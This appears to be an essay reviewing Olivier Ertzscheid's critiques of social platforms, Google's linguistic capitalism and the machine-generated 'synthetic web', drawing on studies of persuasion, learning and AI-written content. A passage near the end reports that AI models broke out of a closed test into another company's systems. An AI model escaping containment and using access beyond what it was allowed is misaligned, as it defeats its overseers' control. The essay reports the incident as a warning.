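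The order of events complicates this account. *Social Media and the Dynamics of Protests*, a working paper based on data from the uprising, shows that local street protests triggered the formation of large Facebook communities. Many people had evidently met at a roundabout before they met online. Facebook could still have sustained and radicalized a protest that already existed.

The sociologist Jen Schradie objected in *Debate* to the idea of a Facebook revolution. She pointed out that both popular versions, the inspiring one about spontaneous revolt and the alarming one about manipulation, put the main actors outside France, in Silicon Valley or Russia. Ertzscheid's version is open to the same complaint, since platform architecture does little to explain why these people were angry about this tax.

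openDemocracy's *Gilets Jaunes and the two faces of Facebook* gave the design a friendlier reading. It described the groups as digital citizens' assemblies in which people shared popular ideas and developed them, and noted that the government had cancelled the fuel taxes and raised the minimum wage. The features that spread indignation can also help people with a reasonable grievance to find one another. Gibson's "for good or ill" covers both cases, and Ertzscheid himself, in Rouet's summary, regards Facebook as ambivalent by nature.

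### Three changes to the web

Ertzscheid attributes the way the web now works to three changes, which Rouet considered central to the book. The first is "people rather than documents", the theme of the 2009 article. The second is "following rather than navigating". Readers on the early web moved between pages by choosing links and could reach pages the first author had never heard of, whereas readers on a platform follow accounts and wait for the feed to deliver posts. The third is constant consultation, which smartphones made possible. Ertzscheid adds that people who can consult everything at any time must themselves be permanently available to others, a point Rouet considered relevant to teleworking.

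The change that matters for Ertzscheid's argument is that users lost control over the order in which they see posts. Following is not harmful in itself. Many blog readers in the 2000s followed sites through feed readers, programs that collected new posts from those sites and showed them in chronological order, without a company deciding what came first.

The description is also dated. TikTok's algorithm fills the main feed with videos from strangers, based on what each viewer has watched, and its rivals have copied this. In November 2025, an American judge found in an antitrust case against Meta that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends. Many users now neither navigate nor follow, which goes a step beyond what Ertzscheid worried about.

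Berners-Lee devised the web's page language (HTML), its addresses and its protocol for fetching pages, and patented none of them. Ertzscheid writes that we are losing everything Berners-Lee invented and gave away. Publishing once meant writing a page in an open language, and now usually means filling in a box on a company's site, under the company's rules. Taken literally, the claim is false, because the inventions all still work and anybody can still put up a website, as Ertzscheid did with Anne Frank's diary. But there is a real loss, because a right to publish matters less when most readers have stopped leaving the platforms.

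### Education and regulation

His remedies are education, regulation that citizens support and legitimise, and democratic control, which he calls an urgent need. Rouet was glad that Ertzscheid had not added to the "sterile" literature against technology. But education fits poorly with the rest of the book, because if architecture creates uses, a well-taught user faces the same button and feed as everybody else. Teaching could still help indirectly, by producing voters who care how platforms work.

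Regulation follows more naturally from his argument, and the European Union has since introduced some. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, the largest platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, assess the risks their design poses to public debate, and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. But users have to select that feed, and anyone who accepts the idea of affordances would expect most people to keep the default. The experiments also give little reason to think that a chronological feed would reduce polarisation. A rule about what the default feed may promote would reach more people, and Facebook's experience with the angry-face reaction suggests that it might harm the companies less than they fear.

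## Generative AI and the synthetic web

The platforms that Ertzscheid criticised in 2020 ranked what people had written. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, software has also been able to do much of the writing. Ertzscheid responded in June 2024 with *Les IA à l'assaut du cyberespace*, subtitled *Vers un web synthétique*. He uses "synthetic web" to mean a web in which machines generate much of the content. He argues that "artificial intelligence" is a misleading name for systems that replace meaning with statistics and industrialise the production of documents. He thinks the owners of the big technology companies now want robots to tell people what to do, what to say and where to look, rather than wanting people to talk to one another or even to robots.

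His complaint about the name "AI" is the easiest to accept. Cédric Villani, a mathematician who wrote a report on AI for the French president in 2018, says in Regards' *L'IA rend fou* (2026) that he soon found the term extremely hard to define. He settled for defining it as any electronic technique that automates a task people would have thought only humans could do. By that definition, a technique stops being AI once people get used to it, as they did with chess programs.

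Bortzmeyer (2025), in *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?*, agrees that "AI" is mainly a marketing term, but argues that people who blame AI for society's troubles share its salesmen's assumption that it is a distinct thing that broke with everything before it. Yet French governments were damaging public services by moving them online well before ChatGPT. This objection applies less to Ertzscheid than to most critics, because he connects generated text with a much older trade in words.

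### The price of a word

Ertzscheid credits the idea of linguistic capitalism to Frédéric Kaplan, a digital humanities researcher in Lausanne, who described it in *Le Monde diplomatique* in 2011. In *Linguistic Capitalism and Algorithmic Mediation* (2014), Kaplan argued that Google earned $50 billion in 2012 by selling words. Each time somebody searches, Google holds an auction among advertisers who want their links to appear beside the results.

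If three businesses want to advertise on searches for the word "vacation", each bids the most it would pay for a click. Google then multiplies each bid by the advertisement's quality score, which ranges from 1 to 10 and is based partly on the advertisement's relevance and how often people click on it.

| Advertiser | Highest bid | Quality score | Bid × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campsite | $2.00 | 6 | 12 |
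| Airline | $3.00 | 3 | 9 |
| Travel agent | $1.00 | 8 | 8 |

The campsite comes first although the airline bid more. In the standard version of this auction, each advertiser pays just enough to stay ahead of the next one down. The campsite needs a score of 9 to match the airline, so it pays 9 ÷ 6, or $1.50 a click. The airline pays 8 ÷ 3, about $2.67, for a lower position. Advertisers pay only when a user clicks. Google keeps the exact calculation of the score secret.

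The prices of words such as "snowboarding" and "bikini" change with the seasons, and the price of "gold" changes with people's fears about the economy. Kaplan thought this market gave Google a reason to make people's language more regular. Few advertisers bid on misspelled words, so correcting a spelling gives Google a word it can sell. Autocompletion also moves people towards common phrases. He called the result an "economy of expression", in which a company gains more from taking part in what people write than from catching their attention. He cautioned that autocompletion might not deliberately favour lucrative words, and he presented the idea of languages becoming more regular as a hypothesis for linguists to monitor.

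Ertzscheid was less careful in 2020, when he said that words lose their meaning once they have a price. Digital Culture Research Network's *A critique of linguistic capitalism (and an artistic intervention)* (2018), a seminar announcement from Nottingham, makes the same claim. The claim is wrong as a description of the auction. The campsite bids on "vacation" because people who type the word probably want one, and advertisers have to work out whether someone searching for "jaguar" wants a car or a cat. But the auction does discard much of the searcher's situation. A widow searching for "flowers" for a funeral can set off the same bidding as a couple planning a wedding.

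### Selling sentences

The remark better suits companies that sell generated text to software developers. They usually charge by the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word. The price of a token doesn't depend on its meaning, so "love" costs the same as "the", whereas the price of a word in Google's auction depended on what it meant to buyers.

The company also sells something different, the writing itself. In 2012, a tenant with a broken boiler might have searched for "boiler repair", and Google would have sold those words to plumbers, but she would have written to her landlord herself. Now a chatbot can write the letter, and the letting agent can use another, perhaps from the same company, to summarise it and draft a refusal. Kaplan's *Linguistic Prostheses* sorts such tools into nine kinds, from autocompletion to assistants and representatives. The older advertising business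 also continues, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

Ertzscheid raises the question of a new "lutte des classes linguistiques", or linguistic class struggle. The phrase makes most sense as a point about who owns the means of producing text. Kaplan similarly worries that language skills could become "proletarianised". In Marx's account, craftsmen lost their skills to machines and then had to work for the machines' owners. A translator who once sold translations and now earns less for correcting a machine's is in much the same position, especially if engineers trained the machine on translators' work. *Usages et non-usage de l'intelligence artificielle dans l'éducation* (Perret, 2026), a set of seminar slides by an information scientist in Lyon, cites Ertzscheid's 2024 work on how AI intensifies work and lowers the skill it requires.

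But language divided people into classes before generative AI. People who write fluent administrative French have always had an advantage over those who don't, and chatbots narrow the gap. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) that by late 2024 about 18% of the text in complaints to an American financial regulator came from language models. The share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees. Since the technology hurts translators but helps people who file complaints, it is hard to say which side of the struggle "users" are on.

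### Statistics instead of meaning

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and uses these to calculate which token is likely to come next. During training, software adjusts billions of such numbers to improve the predictions. Nobody enters definitions, but "boiler" and "radiator" end up with similar lists because people use them in similar sentences. Ertzscheid is therefore right to describe these systems as statistical, but the word "instead" is doubtful because the statistics may be how a model captures meaning.

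Lakel (2025) offers one reason to think so in *Ne dites plus LLM*. He proposes calling these systems models of discourse, because what people write already reflects regularities in the world, how creatures with bodies think, and the society they live in. A model trained on enough tenants' letters can learn from the text alone that boilers tend to fail in winter.

Mathematics is a harder test. Language models can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step against fixed rules and rejects text that merely resembles a proof. If Ertzscheid means that statistical systems can only imitate reasoning, these proofs are counterexamples to his claim.

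The best reply available to Ertzscheid is in Perret's slides. Perret grants that a language model has a kind of meaning, made of relations between words, and even that ChatGPT "understands" how to communicate. But in information science, meaning also connects words with things, and documents with the facts they support. Perret cites Briet, for whom a document is evidence of a fact, and says that language models produce plausible text instead of evidence. This reply suits Ertzscheid well because he used Briet's antelope to explain what social networks do to people.

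With this reply, he can also accept the proofs. A Lean proof needs no witness, because anyone can rerun the check. A chatbot's account of what a minister said is worth little until somebody traces it to a recording or someone who was there. Even in mathematics, a person has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the question mathematicians were asking, because Lean can't.

Perret adds a weaker argument, that error rates keep falling but can never reach zero. He quotes the analyst Benedict Evans, who says that he can't rely on a table with any mistakes in it, whether it is 85% or 91% correct. But people do rely on colleagues who make mistakes, because they know who made the table, what kind of mistake that person tends to make, and whom to ask about a strange figure. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) uses Plato's reflections on writing to understand the automation of language, which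 is a useful comparison here. Plato's Socrates complained that nobody can question a written text. People can question a chatbot, but they have nobody to hold responsible for what it produces.

### How much of the web is synthetic?

Kaplan had already described a synthetic web in 2014, though he did not use that term. He distinguished "primary" text, which people write entirely themselves, from "secondary" text, which algorithms have heavily shaped. Secondary text included spam, machine translations, automatic summaries and Wikipedia articles that bots had tidied. He feared a loop in which language models learn odd phrases from secondary text and suggest them to people, who then use them.

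Brian Thompson and colleagues measured one part of this in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024). Of the 6.4 billion sentences they studied, in 90 languages, 57% belonged to sets of translations in at least three languages, and their low quality suggested machine translation. The figure doesn't apply to the whole web, because the collection contained only sentences with a counterpart in another language. But it shows that machine translation was filling parts of the web, especially in less common languages, without chatbots.

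Estimates of the machine-written share of new pages vary widely. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff examined nearly 3,000 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. Their detection software, set to wrongly flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, flagged about 5% of the new ones. Liang and colleagues put the share of machine-written text in corporate press releases at up to 24%. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing company Graphite analysed a sample of 65,000 English-language web articles. By late 2024, about half of the new articles in the sample were mostly machine-written, after which the share levelled off.

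The differences are plausible, since Wikipedia, unlike a cheap marketing site, has volunteers who delete bad articles. Graphite's sample also probably contains too little journalism, because it came from a public archive of web pages that many newspapers block. All these figures depend on software that can tell human writing from AI writing. Kaplan expected this to be difficult, and it is harder when a person has rewritten a chatbot's draft.

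On this evidence, Ertzscheid is right about a large part of what people publish. The evidence supports him less on what they read, because Graphite also found that people had written about 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's results. But readers may not open those articles. Google now places a generated summary, or AI Overview, above many results, and in July 2026 Ertzscheid asked in the title of a blog post whether this was Cronos devouring his children. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because people may ask different questions in the searches that produce them. Still, if people read only summaries of human-written articles, the web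 would be synthetic in the way that matters to the writers.

### Colleagues, classmates and control

By 2026 Ertzscheid worried about groups of people as much as about texts. In *La fable et le mythe. L’IA et la fin des collectifs*, an essay for the review AOC that he later reposted on his blog, Ertzscheid (2026) makes the new claim that AI dissolves collectives. He notes that the American company Anthropic has named its strongest models Fable and Mythos, and concludes that AI is above all a story. He still credits Kaplan with the concept of linguistic capitalism, and still thinks that AI systems exhaust language.

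Ertzscheid writes that critics of AI usually discuss its environmental harm or the loss of professional skills, and say less about how people coordinate. People in a workplace coordinate through authority, rules, routine, negotiation and trust, and newcomers learn by taking a limited part in the work. Once an AI assistant is always available, he argues, people turn to it first, and their exchanges with one another become a *tâche de fond* (a background task) when they ought to be *le fond de la tâche* (the substance of the task).

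Suppose a new employee doesn't know how to answer an angry client. She would once have asked the colleague at the next desk, who would have learned that the client was angry and perhaps remembered why. An AI assistant may give her better advice, but if she asks it instead, her colleague hears nothing about the client. Ertzscheid attributes this choice to the availability bias, but psychologists use that term for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. His own term "affordance" fits better, because the assistant's design makes asking it the easiest thing to do.

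In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom had an early AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most, apparently because the software passed on the habits of the best agents. Agents who had used it still worked faster than before when the software was down, so the newcomers had learned from their colleagues without meeting them. This goes against the fear that assistants necessarily deskill people. It doesn't answer Ertzscheid's new worry, because the study measured how agents handled text chats with customers, not whether they knew their coworkers.

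Perret cites work by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, since published as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), in which nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with or without a chatbot. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice, but 17% worse in an exam they then took without it. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers largely removed the harm. Both versions used the same technology with different interfaces, so the result is much what one would expect from Ertzscheid's writing on platform design. Perret suggests teaching pupils to manage without generative AI. That would protect their skills, but given the experiment's results, teachers could also choose a better-designed tool.

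Ertzscheid has also come to take warnings about losing control of AI more seriously. He accepts that such warnings often helped companies raise money. In July 2026, however, OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a closed test and into another company's systems. In *L’Intelligence artificielle comme nécrotechnie. Vers un dépassement des limites informationnelles anthropologiques*, Ertzscheid (2026) calls the idea that the warnings are aimed at investors "consoling" and says that it no longer holds. He now considers chaos caused by AI plausible, though he is writing about loss of control, not human extinction. The post presents eleven "anthropological informational limits" that he believes AI is exceeding, and he treats the incident as the crossing of a limit. The post is also hard to reconcile with a narrow reading of "statistics instead of meaning", because software that only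 imitated an attack would not have broken into another company's systems.

### Owning a capable machine

If these systems are as capable as the proofs suggest, some of his complaints are weaker. In the AOC essay he writes that users together teach the machines far more than the machines can return to each of them. That was a reasonable complaint about autocompletion, but it is less convincing for someone who contributed a few forum posts and now gets competent help with a lease, a tax form and a child's algebra. The complaint about who receives the profits remains, and a professional writer whose books helped train the system has a better claim to a share than the forum contributor does.

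Ertzscheid's point about ownership gets stronger as text generators improve, because good ones are harder to refuse. A law firm that has stopped training junior staff to draft contracts can't easily give up a good generator, even if the price doubles. Competition limits this dependence, as do companies such as France's Mistral, which publish some models for anyone to download. A university could run such a model on its own machines without depending on a platform. That would address the ownership problem, but it wouldn't help the colleagues of people who use the model.

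More capable models also strengthen the claim that robots will tell people what to do and say. Readers can often tell that a post in a feed is nonsense, but they may have no way to judge expert advice and every reason to follow it. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). A model's persuasiveness depended more on its instructions and the training developers added after it had learned to predict text than on its size. The most persuasive methods also tended to make the model's statements less accurate. The company that runs a model usually controls both the extra training and the standing instructions, and the person asking for advice normally sees neither.
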